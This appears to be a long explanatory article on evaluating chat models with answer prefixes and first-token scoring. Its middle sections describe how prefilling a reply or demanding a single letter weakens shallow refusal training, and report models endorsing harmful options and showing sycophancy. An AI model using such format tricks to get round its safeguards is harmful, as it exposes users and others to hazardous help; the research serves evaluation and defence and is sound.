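Chat models usually don't start a reply with an option letter, which makes first-token scoring unreliable. When Cappelletti and colleagues added an answer prefix for eight models, average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points without any change to the models.

### The first-token rule and its two failures

First-token scoring compares P(*a* | x), the probability of each option letter *a* after the whole input x. Software often rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one:

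rescaled P(*a*) = P(*a* | x) / M(x), where M(x) is the sum of P(*b* | x) over all the option letters *b*.

Guo and colleagues define the option mass, M(x), as the share of the next-token probability that falls on permitted answers. Rescaling doesn't change which letter wins, but it hides how small the option mass was. A letter with a probability of 0.0006 rescales to 60% if the other three letters total 0.0004.

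Misalignment, where the most probable token is not an option letter, can be detected by checking that token. Misinterpretation is harder to detect because the token is an option letter, and so passes the check, but it only begins a sentence instead of giving an answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model "enters answer mode", meaning that its most probable token is one of the candidate answers, from whether the most probable candidate is correct. A prefix is meant to achieve the first of these. If the model has learned the wrong answer, a prefix will mostly make the wrong letter easier to read.

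The probability of an answer letter can also be split among several tokens, such as "A", " A" and "a". Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.28, "a" 0.10 and "b" 0.02. The most probable single token is "B", but the two forms of A add up to 0.38 and the two forms of B to only 0.32. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences against misuse of language models, therefore combines the probabilities of equivalent tokens before choosing an answer, and reports many cases in which this changed the top answer.

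### What a prefix changes in the calculation

This example reuses the glucose question, with the options reordered so that the correct one, the GLUT4 transporter, is now C. The table shows invented next-token probabilities for a chat model, first directly after the generation prompt and then after the prefix "The correct option is:". It omits the spaces before the letters.

| Next token | No prefix | With prefix |
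|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | under 0.01 |
| "Glucose" | 0.25 | under 0.01 |
| "A" | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| "B" | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "C" | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "D" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All four letters together | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Without the prefix, first-token scoring picks A and marks the question wrong. Both failures contribute, because the model would probably have started its reply with "The", and most of the probability on "A" belongs to replies that begin "A muscle cell". With the prefix, first-token scoring picks C.

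The change comes from conditioning, which means calculating a probability given that something else has already happened. A written reply can reach its answer through many openings, so the probability that it ends in answer *a* is a sum over all of them:

P(final answer is *a* | x) = Σ P(*o* | x) × P(final answer is *a* | x, *o*), summed over every opening *o*.

Suppose the model opens with "The correct option is" 60% of the time and then gives C in 80% of cases. It opens with "Glucose enters" 25% of the time and "A muscle cell" 5% of the time, and after either one it reaches C in 60% of cases. It writes a bare "C" 4% of the time, and the remaining openings never lead to C. The total for C is

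0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.70.

So 70% of the written replies would end in C, but first-token scoring without a prefix counts only the last term, 0.04. Adding the prefix fixes one opening, and scoring then uses the probability of C after that opening, 0.80. This is much closer to 0.70, but it still comes from one term rather than the whole sum. If the other openings usually led to a different answer, scoring with the prefix could select an answer that most of the model's own replies would not give.

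*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026), a study of how to train reasoning models, splits replies into a first token and a continuation in the same way. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely about 0.00001. When Kim and No forced the reply to start with the twentieth most likely token, the model still solved 85.4% of the problems, against 87.7% with the most likely one. The rest of the reply became more varied in content.

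An unusual opening therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a worse answer. But the models in that experiment could still work through the problem after the first token. A prefix that ends in "is:" prompts the model to answer immediately, so it can reduce accuracy more on questions that need several steps.

### How far first tokens and written answers disagreed

In 2024, before anyone had measured the effects of answer prefixes in detail, Wang and colleagues measured the problem that prefixes address. They tested six chat models: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The main test used 414 Pew Research Center survey questions about public issues, each asked ten times with the options in a different order. The researchers checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer that a trained classifier found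 in the written reply.

For the smallest Llama 2, first-token scoring and the model's written answer disagreed on up to 66.2% of questions. Disagreement fell with size among the Llama 2 models, to as little as 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused as many as 51.4% of the questions, but many mismatches did not involve refusals. First-token scoring could register a refusal because the survey options included "Refused".

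The researchers tried to fix the mismatch with format instructions. The loosest instruction was to select one of the options, a stricter one was to give only a single letter, and the strictest was to start with a single letter. For five of the six models, mismatches were less common with the strictest instruction than with the loosest, but they did not disappear.

A fourth version demonstrated the format with an example containing placeholder options and the line "Answer: C". It worked worse than the strictest instruction for five of the six models. With the example, first-token scoring picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example's answer to "A/B/C", choices moved towards A and B.

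First-token scoring also underrated some models on MMLU, whose questions have right answers. The 7B Llama 2 scored 41.0% on its written replies and 34.9% by first token, while the 13B version scored 47.6% and 40.2%. The gap was under 2 points for the 70B version and under 1 point for the three Mistral models. Wang and colleagues recommended reading the written reply. They put all their instructions in the user's turn, so each model's reply could still begin with any words.

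### Eight models on fourteen test sets

Cappelletti and colleagues put the words in the assistant's turn instead. Their eight chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, came from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The fourteen multiple-choice test sets were:

- general knowledge: MMLU
- reading and science: RACE, OpenBookQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge
- social and everyday judgement: Social IQa, Moral Stories and CommonsenseQA
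- stories and timing: Story Cloze, HellaSwag and MC-TACO
- mathematics and logic: MathQA and LogiQA

They scored each model by first token under three conditions. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second added a format instruction, "Please answer only with", followed by the list of options. The third replaced that instruction with a prefix after the generation prompt: "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ", including the final space. They did not report results for the instruction and the prefix combined.

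The table shows the average change from the ordinary prompt, in points. The paper reports the averages for the prefix, and the averages for the instruction are calculated from the paper's scores on each test set. The last two columns show how often on MMLU the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary was a valid option.

| Model | Prefix | Format instruction | Valid first token, no prefix | Valid first token, with prefix |
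|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +25.9 | +23.1 | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-7B | +14.9 | +8.0 | 0.0% | 56.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | +7.3 | +3.7 | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.0 | +0.8 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | +3.4 | −4.0 | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +3.0 | −4.1 | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | +2.4 | −1.2 | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Ministral-8B | +1.8 | −4.0 | 37.1% | 55.3% |

Every model had a higher average score with the prefix than with an instruction to give only an option, but the largest gain was nearly as large with the instruction. Gemma-2-9B gained 25.9 points with the prefix and 23.1 with the instruction. The prefix has a clearer advantage for the four models at the bottom, whose average scores fell with the instruction. Part of that fall comes from ARC-Easy, where the instruction lowered the score of every model except the two Gemmas by more than 11 points. The paper doesn't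 explain why.

The prefix raised the score in 100 of the 112 pairings of a model with a test set, left it unchanged in 5 and lowered it in 7. Six of the seven losses were 2.2 points or less. The exception was Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, which fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The instruction lowered that score too, to 65.7%, so the loss isn't specific to the prefix. The instruction also gave a higher score than the prefix in some pairings, such as Llama-3.1-8B on MC-TACO (89.7% against 82.5%).

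### Whether the letter is really the next token

Cappelletti and colleagues ran a second test on four of the test sets, in which they took the model's most probable token from its entire vocabulary. If that token wasn't a valid option, they counted the answer as wrong.

Under this stricter rule, the prefix raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 6.4% to 64.0%. Under the usual rule, it raised the score only from 63.1% to 68.4%, so the usual score didn't show most of the prefix's effect on what the model would write next.

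Without the prefix, the two Gemma models scored zero on all four test sets because they always began their answers with "The", as in "The correct answer is", rather than with the letter of an option.

The prefix did not always make a valid option letter the most probable first token. On MMLU, Phi-4's most probable first token was still not a valid option on 59% of questions. On Social IQa, adding the prefix lowered the share of valid first tokens for two models, from 94.3% to 71.5% for Ministral-8B and from 56.5% to 53.9% for Mistral-Nemo. Even with a prefix, evaluators need to check how often the first token is valid for each model and test set.

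The ordinary score can still be useful when few first tokens are valid. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses first-token scoring without a prefix, on the grounds that the letters' relative probabilities mean something even if the model would have started with filler. That was true of Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its top token was a valid option only 2.4% of the time, but ranking just the letters gave the right answer on 97.1% of questions. Gemma-2-9B had no valid first tokens on SciQ and scored only 31.8% by the same method, but it scored 98.1% with the format instruction.

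Guo and colleagues found the same unreliability when they estimated a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, these two words together had a median probability below one in ten million for three Qwen3 models. Comparing the two probabilities still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUC of 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a different task with similarly tiny option masses, the same kind of comparison did no better than chance. Low option mass is therefore a warning that the score may not work, but only checking it against the right answers can show whether it does.

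**Calibration.** Option probabilities can also measure a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Cappelletti and colleagues checked the calibration of four of the models on four test sets, using three measures. Adaptive calibration error sorts the predictions into groups of equal size and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The prefix improved 46 of the 48 results and made the other two only slightly worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced adaptive calibration error from 0.206 to 0.129 on MMLU and from 0.444 to 0.252 on OpenBookQA.

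To detect misinterpretation, where a valid letter merely begins a sentence, the researchers counted the different tokens that came directly after a valid letter. A real choice usually ends there or continues predictably, such as with a full stop, whereas the article "A" can precede almost any noun. They divided the count by the percentage of valid first tokens, so the measure falls automatically when the prefix produces more valid letters. The count itself also fell. Multiplying the published figures by that percentage gives about 42 different second tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU without the prefix and about 5 with it. This evidence is indirect, since nobody read the replies to see what each "A" meant.

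### Cost compared with written answers

Cappelletti and colleagues also let each model write a full reply, then had another language model convert it into an option letter. For the conversion, they tried GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-70B and xFinder, a model trained to extract answers.

With Llama as the reader, prefix scores were about the same as written-answer scores on most test sets. Written answers scored noticeably higher on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, probably because those questions need several steps of reasoning. With xFinder as the reader, the prefix scored higher in most cases, though results on MathQA were mixed. Where the prefix scored higher, some of its advantage may come from the reader's mistakes.

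An answer prefix takes much less computation than a written reply. It adds about a dozen tokens to a single run of the model, whereas a 200-token reply takes 200 runs and a second model to read it. For an evaluator with thousands of questions and many models, this is a strong reason to use a prefix on tests of recall. However, the prefix lowers scores on tests that need visible working.

### How much the prefix's wording matters

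An evaluator could choose whichever prefix wording gives the best score. Cappelletti and colleagues measured how much the wording changes scores by testing ten prefixes, from "I choose: " to a sentence about the "context and underlying assumptions" of the question. On MMLU, the standard deviation across the ten was below 1 point for every model. On Moral Stories it ranged from 2.8 to 9.0 points depending on the model, so a score from a single wording can be misleading there. Gemma-7B averaged 70.4% on Moral Stories across the ten prefixes, 6 points higher than with the default prefix but below the 77.5% it scored without one.

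Some of the published figures for Phi-4 and Zephyr seem to be swapped. On RACE, Phi-4 scored 73.4% with the default prefix but averaged 87.2% over the ten versions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These figures can't both be right, because the default is one of the ten. Zephyr scored 87.3% with the default and averaged 73.4%, and the same reversal appears on ARC-Easy and LogiQA. Swapping the entries back would change each model's average gain by less than a point. It would also remove one of the paper's two examples of a better wording, a gain of 5.8 points for Phi-4 on LogiQA.

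The final space in the default prefix may also matter. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the whitespace study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tested 15 models on MMLU with prompts ending in "Answer:". Every model was 0.1 to 2.5 points more accurate when the space and letter were scored as one token than when the space was in the prompt. The largest effect, more than 11 points, was for Qwen2.5-72B on HellaSwag. The final space may also explain why some models in Cappelletti and colleagues' test still did not put a letter first, but the study did not test this.

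### What a higher score means when the model is the same

An answer prefix raises Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1% without changing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The lower score therefore underestimated what the model knew. The format instruction, a different method, raised the score to 70.2%, which supports this interpretation. The size of the underestimate varies between models, so correcting it can also change their ranking.

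The case is weaker where only the prefix changes the score. On MathQA, Phi-4 scored 25.0% with the ordinary prompt, 24.9% with the instruction and 45.0% with the prefix. The weights are the same in each case, so the model must have had some way of producing those answers, but no second method gives a similar score.

Making an answer readable also doesn't make it good. Guo and colleagues showed this with a task in which models forecast readers' success on a quoted question. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost 1 because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted forecasts together had a probability of about five in a trillion. After the prefix "Out of 100 such readers, about ", the median option mass rose from below one half to above it for all nine models tested.

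The forecasts improved modestly. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUC rose from 0.49, which is no better than chance, to 0.62. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting 50%. Deleting the quoted question's own answer instruction made the Qwen3 models' answers just as readable, with nearly all the probability on permitted forecasts. But across four models, the resulting forecasts ranked the readers' results less accurately than those made with the prefix.

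The measured effect of a prefix also depends on what it is compared with. Cappelletti and colleagues measured their headline gains against first-token scoring without a prefix. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the prefix `The answer is \boxed{` with free written replies, using three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with their thinking modes switched off. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, average accuracy was 77.7% with free replies and 59.9% with the prefix.

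These models often work through a question in their visible reply even with thinking switched off, and the prefix prompts them to answer before they can do so. Losing this working can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, though. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning also removed most of the visible working, but accuracy was still 72.7%, only 5 points below the free replies. Some of the remaining loss may come from answer extraction. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, even if the model corrected itself later, and some models left that box empty, failed to close it or put their working inside it.

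## Why models answer questions in a fixed format that they otherwise refuse

A chat model that refuses a question in conversation will often answer it when the prompt requires a single letter. Models usually refuse in the first few words of a reply, and a fixed answer format leaves little room for those words. A multiple-choice score on a dangerous topic therefore measures a model's knowledge of that topic but is weak evidence of how it would respond to a user.

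### How the first words settle a refusal

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The 7B Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma-7B with "I am unable" 96.7%.

The researchers then tested the effect of such an opening by adding it to the replies of base models, which have had no training in refusing. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that opening usually continues.

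Refusal training seems to work mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers, the next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. A likely reason is that people who write example refusals put the refusal first. Few examples start to answer and then stop, so training has little effect on what the model does once it has started answering. A prefix that starts the answer can therefore also weaken a model's safeguards.

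Newer models follow a similar pattern. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. Across seven models, it predicted refusals with an AUC of at least 0.992.

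Some replies don't decline the request right away. Of 8,512 refusals by those seven models, 31 opened as if the model would comply. In these, the refusal came a median of 22 tokens in, almost always before any of the requested content. The replies stopped at 128 tokens, so the count would miss a later refusal. Another 451 refusals opened by disputing the request or steering the user elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified refusals by 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, with a separate category for replies that discuss the request before declining it. An evaluator who reads only the first few tokens could mistake any of these for answers.

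Models that reason before replying have more time to reach a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several pieces of reasoning for each prompt and several replies from each piece. In all four models they tested, replies from the same piece of reasoning matched more often on whether to refuse than replies from different pieces, so the decision was at least partly open when the reasoning began.

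### Why a prefix differs from a format instruction

An answer prefix supplies the first words of the model's response, so any refusal has to come after them. If the prefix is "The correct option is:", the model would have to break off mid-sentence to refuse.

A format instruction leaves the reply empty, so the model can still begin with any words. The instruction only makes a bare letter more likely and "I cannot" less likely. In Wang and colleagues' survey test, the smallest Llama 2 model still refused many questions.

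Most of the evidence on refusal in multiple-choice tests is about format instructions, so it can't show how much further a prefix would lower the refusal rate.

### Hazardous questions with and without options

In the most detailed study, Epifantsev and colleagues compared two models' replies to the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The researchers made open-ended versions by removing the options and rewording the 830 questions that depended on them. For example, "Which of the following genes" became "What genes".

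They searched the open-ended replies for phrases such as "I cannot", using ten replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. By their counts, Llama refused in 10.1% of its replies and Qwen in 1.3%.

For the multiple-choice version, the researchers used a system message to instruct the model to output only a letter. They took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and counted anything except A, B, C or D as a refusal. This rule would also count a harmless preamble as a refusal, yet the refusal rate was close to zero, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open-ended replies.

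The two versions differed in their system messages as well as their options. The system message for the open-ended prompt asked for an accurate answer. The researchers later separated the effects of some of these differences.

### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, a small trained program that estimates from any layer of a model which token the model will output. This let them track the probabilities of the correct letter and of a word that signals a refusal from layer to layer.

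Llama's signal word was "I", which began 99.5% of its open-ended refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. The researchers call the probability of this word the refusal proxy.

In the multiple-choice version, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise looked the same whether or not the model usually refused the question, and the refusal proxy stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended version, Llama's refusal proxy grew gradually from about layer 11, and more so for questions it usually refused.

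A second test looked for an internal refusal signal. The researchers took the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, for a separate set of prompts and calculated

refusal direction = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts.

They then measured how closely the activations for each WMDP question aligned with this direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At layer 11, the questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple choice, about a third as high. Harmless questions scored about 0.03, so the multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless by this measure. Even the open-ended versions scored far below a reference set of plainly harmful prompts, which scored about 0.34.

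These results show that the refusal signal is weaker in multiple choice, but not that choosing a letter weakens it. To test whether it does, the researchers switched off ten of Llama's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They chose the heads that contributed most to the four answer letters and used questions that the model usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice.

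Switching off the answer-letter heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal proxy, the probability of "I", from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers changed little. The answer-letter heads therefore hold back refusals to some extent, but the correct letter was still more than ten times as likely as "I". The refusal proxy also did not recover when the system message required a single letter, the condition that had nearly eliminated refusals.

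### The demand for one letter

Epifantsev and colleagues next varied the parts of the multiple-choice prompt, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple choice. The refusal proxy was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. It was between 0.34 and 0.52 when the prompt also explained that the question was multiple choice with one correct option. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

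The result was about the same across three wordings of the instruction, and whether the instruction was in the system message or the user message. This suggests that requiring a letter, rather than presenting options, suppresses refusal.

However, the researchers checked the refusal proxy only on open-ended replies. When a prompt includes options, "I" could also begin an answer such as "I would choose B". Some of the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 may therefore reflect fewer preambles of this kind rather than fewer refusals. Reading the full replies to prompts that lack the format instruction would show how many were refusals.

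The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weak because the model rarely refused. Only 67 questions drew any refusal, and it answered 40 of those correctly in multiple choice. Its similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both versions, and switching off its answer-letter heads did not bring refusals back. On those 40 questions, the format instruction did make the model commit to a letter. The Qwen results therefore support the finding about how the letter is chosen better than the finding about refusal. Both models are small, and the study does not establish whether larger ones work the same way.

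### Harmful options and the option to refuse

Larger models can also become more compliant when they have to choose an option. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to decline. They tested 14 models with prompts that ranged from an open question to an explicit demand to choose and explain. They counted a reply as unsafe if it gave harmful help or endorsed a harmful option.

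On the Chinese questions, the share of GPT-4o's replies that were unsafe rose from 1.0% to 31.0% when the model had to choose an answer instead of responding freely. DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed much less, rising from near zero to 1.7% and 5.7%, respectively. Developers therefore can't assume that the effect disappears in large models.

Many models started refusing again when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure. Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe replies, for example, fell from 78.0% to 6.0%.

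Chen and colleagues then added a fifth option, to refuse. The table shows the share of unsafe replies on the English questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

Most of these models began to refuse often once refusal was one of the permitted answers. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option only 2% of the time, though it declined in its own words in another third of its replies.

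The options mattered more in Chen and colleagues' study than in the WMDP study. Removing them, while still asking for an answer and an explanation, cut the share of GPT-4o's replies that were unsafe from 31.0% to 8.7%. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' options supplied harmful content that the model could endorse, while Epifantsev and colleagues measured only the start of a reply to an ordinary test question. When Chen and colleagues gave four models harmless options, the models still picked one, but at most 2.0% of their replies contained detailed harmful content, compared with 26.7% to 71.0% when the options were harmful.

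### Models can learn to refuse in multiple choice

Models can be trained to refuse even in a fixed format. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse hazardous biology questions in multiple choice. Ordinary refusal training lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 1.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was declining to choose rather than choosing badly.

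The model given ordinary refusal training also refused too much, rejecting 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions from MMLU in one comparison. The researchers' own method, which also trains the model to predict the hazardous answers after a special marker that never appears in normal use, reduced this to 33. However, the model's accuracy on hazardous questions was 17.9% with this method, higher than with ordinary refusal training.

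Chen and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B, where training only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions made the model refuse harmless ones too. After they trained it on 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions, unsafe replies on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. Models may therefore answer harmful questions when the format changes partly because their refusal training consists mostly of open-ended requests.

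### Safety scores in the two formats

The answer format also changes scores on safety tests that don't involve dangerous knowledge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The tests covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and agreeing with a user's stated views (sycophancy). Higher scores are better on every test.

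| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

All three safety scores were higher in the open-ended version, but the MMLU score was lower. The sycophancy score may have been lower in multiple choice because that format displays the flattering answer as an option, though the experiment doesn't test this.

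The format also changed which model scored higher. On the 70 sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% in multiple choice. In the open-ended version, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

These differences reflect both the format and the scoring method, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Some open-ended MMLU questions also referred to options that had been removed. Excluding the three that Gringras identified reduced the MMLU difference from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the runs that called the models directly. The results show that safety scores from the two formats aren't interchangeable, but they don't measure whether models refuse hazardous questions.

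### What a forced score on a dangerous topic measures

Evaluators have good reason to force answers in a capability test, because counting refusals as wrong can badly underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows the answers to 80% of the questions but refuses half of them at random would score only 40%. Refusals are also less durable than knowledge. Qi and colleagues note that further training, even on harmless data, can weaken them. Evaluators who want to know what a model could reveal if its safeguards failed therefore have reason to keep refusals out of the score.

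Llama-3.1-8B gets credit on WMDP for giving the correct letter on questions that it would usually decline to answer for a user. The score is therefore a poor measure of safety, since a high one doesn't show that the model gives hazardous information freely.

A low multiple-choice score doesn't show that a model's written replies are safe, because a wrong written answer can still contain dangerous information. Lee and colleagues tested a model after unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. It scored 22.9% on the multiple-choice WMDP biology questions, about what guessing would give. When asked the questions without options, it refused only 0.4% of them and answered 91.2% incorrectly. At least one of three language-model judges found usable hazardous details in 13.8% of its replies.

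Choosing the right option is also easier than producing the answer. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.2% on the biology questions with options and 42.7% without them. It refused only 0.5% of the open-ended questions, so refusals explain almost none of the difference. More of it probably comes from guessing, clues in the options and the change in scoring method. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much hazardous information a model could produce, even if the model never refused.

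Some evaluations already measure knowledge and refusal separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports both accuracy on hazardous questions and refusal rates. Every model tested scored above the human expert baseline of 60.5% on the WMDP biology questions. Reasoning models were generally more accurate than their standard counterparts, but their refusal results were mixed and sometimes worse, so one measure can't replace the other.

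Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting an open-ended test alongside any multiple-choice safety score. A high open-ended refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model could get one by refusing harmless questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biological research prompts. It therefore includes benign prompts and measures how well each model's refusals distinguish between levels of risk.

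## Prefixes and templates for models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a separate part of the assistant's turn called a thinking block. An answer prefix at the start of the turn replaces that block, so the model answers without the reasoning whose benefit the evaluator may be trying to measure.

### Three ways to start the assistant's turn

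A reasoning model's template marks the start and end of the thinking block with separate markers, and software treats the text after the end marker as the answer. The markers differ between model families. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 use a pair of tags containing the word "think", while the Apertus models use tokens named as an inner prefix and suffix, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

The table shows three strings that can follow the generation prompt.

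| String | Contents, in order | What the model should write next |
|---|---|---|
| Opened thinking block | Thinking-start marker, one line break | Its reasoning, the thinking-end marker and an answer |
| Empty thinking block | Thinking-start marker, blank line, thinking-end marker, blank line | An answer |
| Prefix after thinking | Thinking-start marker, the model's own reasoning, thinking-end marker, blank line, "The correct option is:" | An option letter |

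The chat template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, always adds an opening `<think>` tag. Qwen3's template adds an empty thinking block, `<think></think>`, when the user sets `enable_thinking` to false. When thinking is on, the template adds neither, and the model opens the block itself, as Hugging Face explains.

The empty reasoning block works because Qwen3 was trained on that format. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that mixed examples with and without reasoning, and the examples without reasoning kept an empty block directly before the answer.

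If an evaluator puts "The correct option is:" directly after Qwen3's generation prompt, the model has already begun its answer, so the next token is likely to be a letter and the model never opens a thinking block. QwQ's template already opens the block, so the same words become the start of the reasoning, and a letter there is a first guess that the model might later revise. In both cases, first-token scoring records an answer the model gives before it has reasoned.

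Writing an empty thinking block by hand can have a different effect from switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that accept images and video, compared the two. For the Qwen3.5 models, the prompts are identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the thinking prompt also contains a setting meant to make the model reason, which remains when the block is left empty. These models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video with an empty block than with thinking off.

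### Whether the choice of markers matters

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared two pairs of thinking markers on OpenThinker-7B, a small model from the OpenThoughts project. The project had trained the model with the first pair, which came from Sky-T1, another open model. The second was DeepSeek-R1's shorter pair.

| Test | Sky-T1 markers | DeepSeek-R1 markers |
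|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.8% | 33.6% |

The researchers called the results roughly equivalent and adopted the shorter markers. That description is fair for the four tests where the gap is under 1.5 points, and the 6-point gap on AIME 2025 is only about two of 30 questions. The programming gap is harder to dismiss because it is about 42 of 511 problems. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team retrained the model with the new markers or only tested it with them. If they only tested it, the model was using a format it hadn't been trained on.

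Guha and colleagues also describe an experiment that removes the chat template completely, but the results they print come from varying the system message of a different model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which switches its reasoning on or off through that message. On AIME 2025, it scored 45.3% with reasoning on, 2.0% with reasoning off and 42.7% with no system message. On GPQA Diamond, the corresponding scores were 55.9%, 34.7% and 23.2%. The last is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of those answers may have been unreadable. These results show that a reasoning switch can greatly affect scores, but they don't show the effect of removing the template.

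A reasoning switch in the system message is also only a format instruction, which a model may not follow. When the switch was set to off, 1,681 of 3,127 replies still began with a thinking-start marker.

### A prefilled thinking block at equal token budgets

An evaluator can also write the model's thinking for it. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, filled the thinking block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continue from there.

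On two tests of formal theorem proving, the model did as well with this dummy block as with normal thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. On most of the mathematics and programming tests, normal thinking was more accurate on a single attempt but used more tokens.

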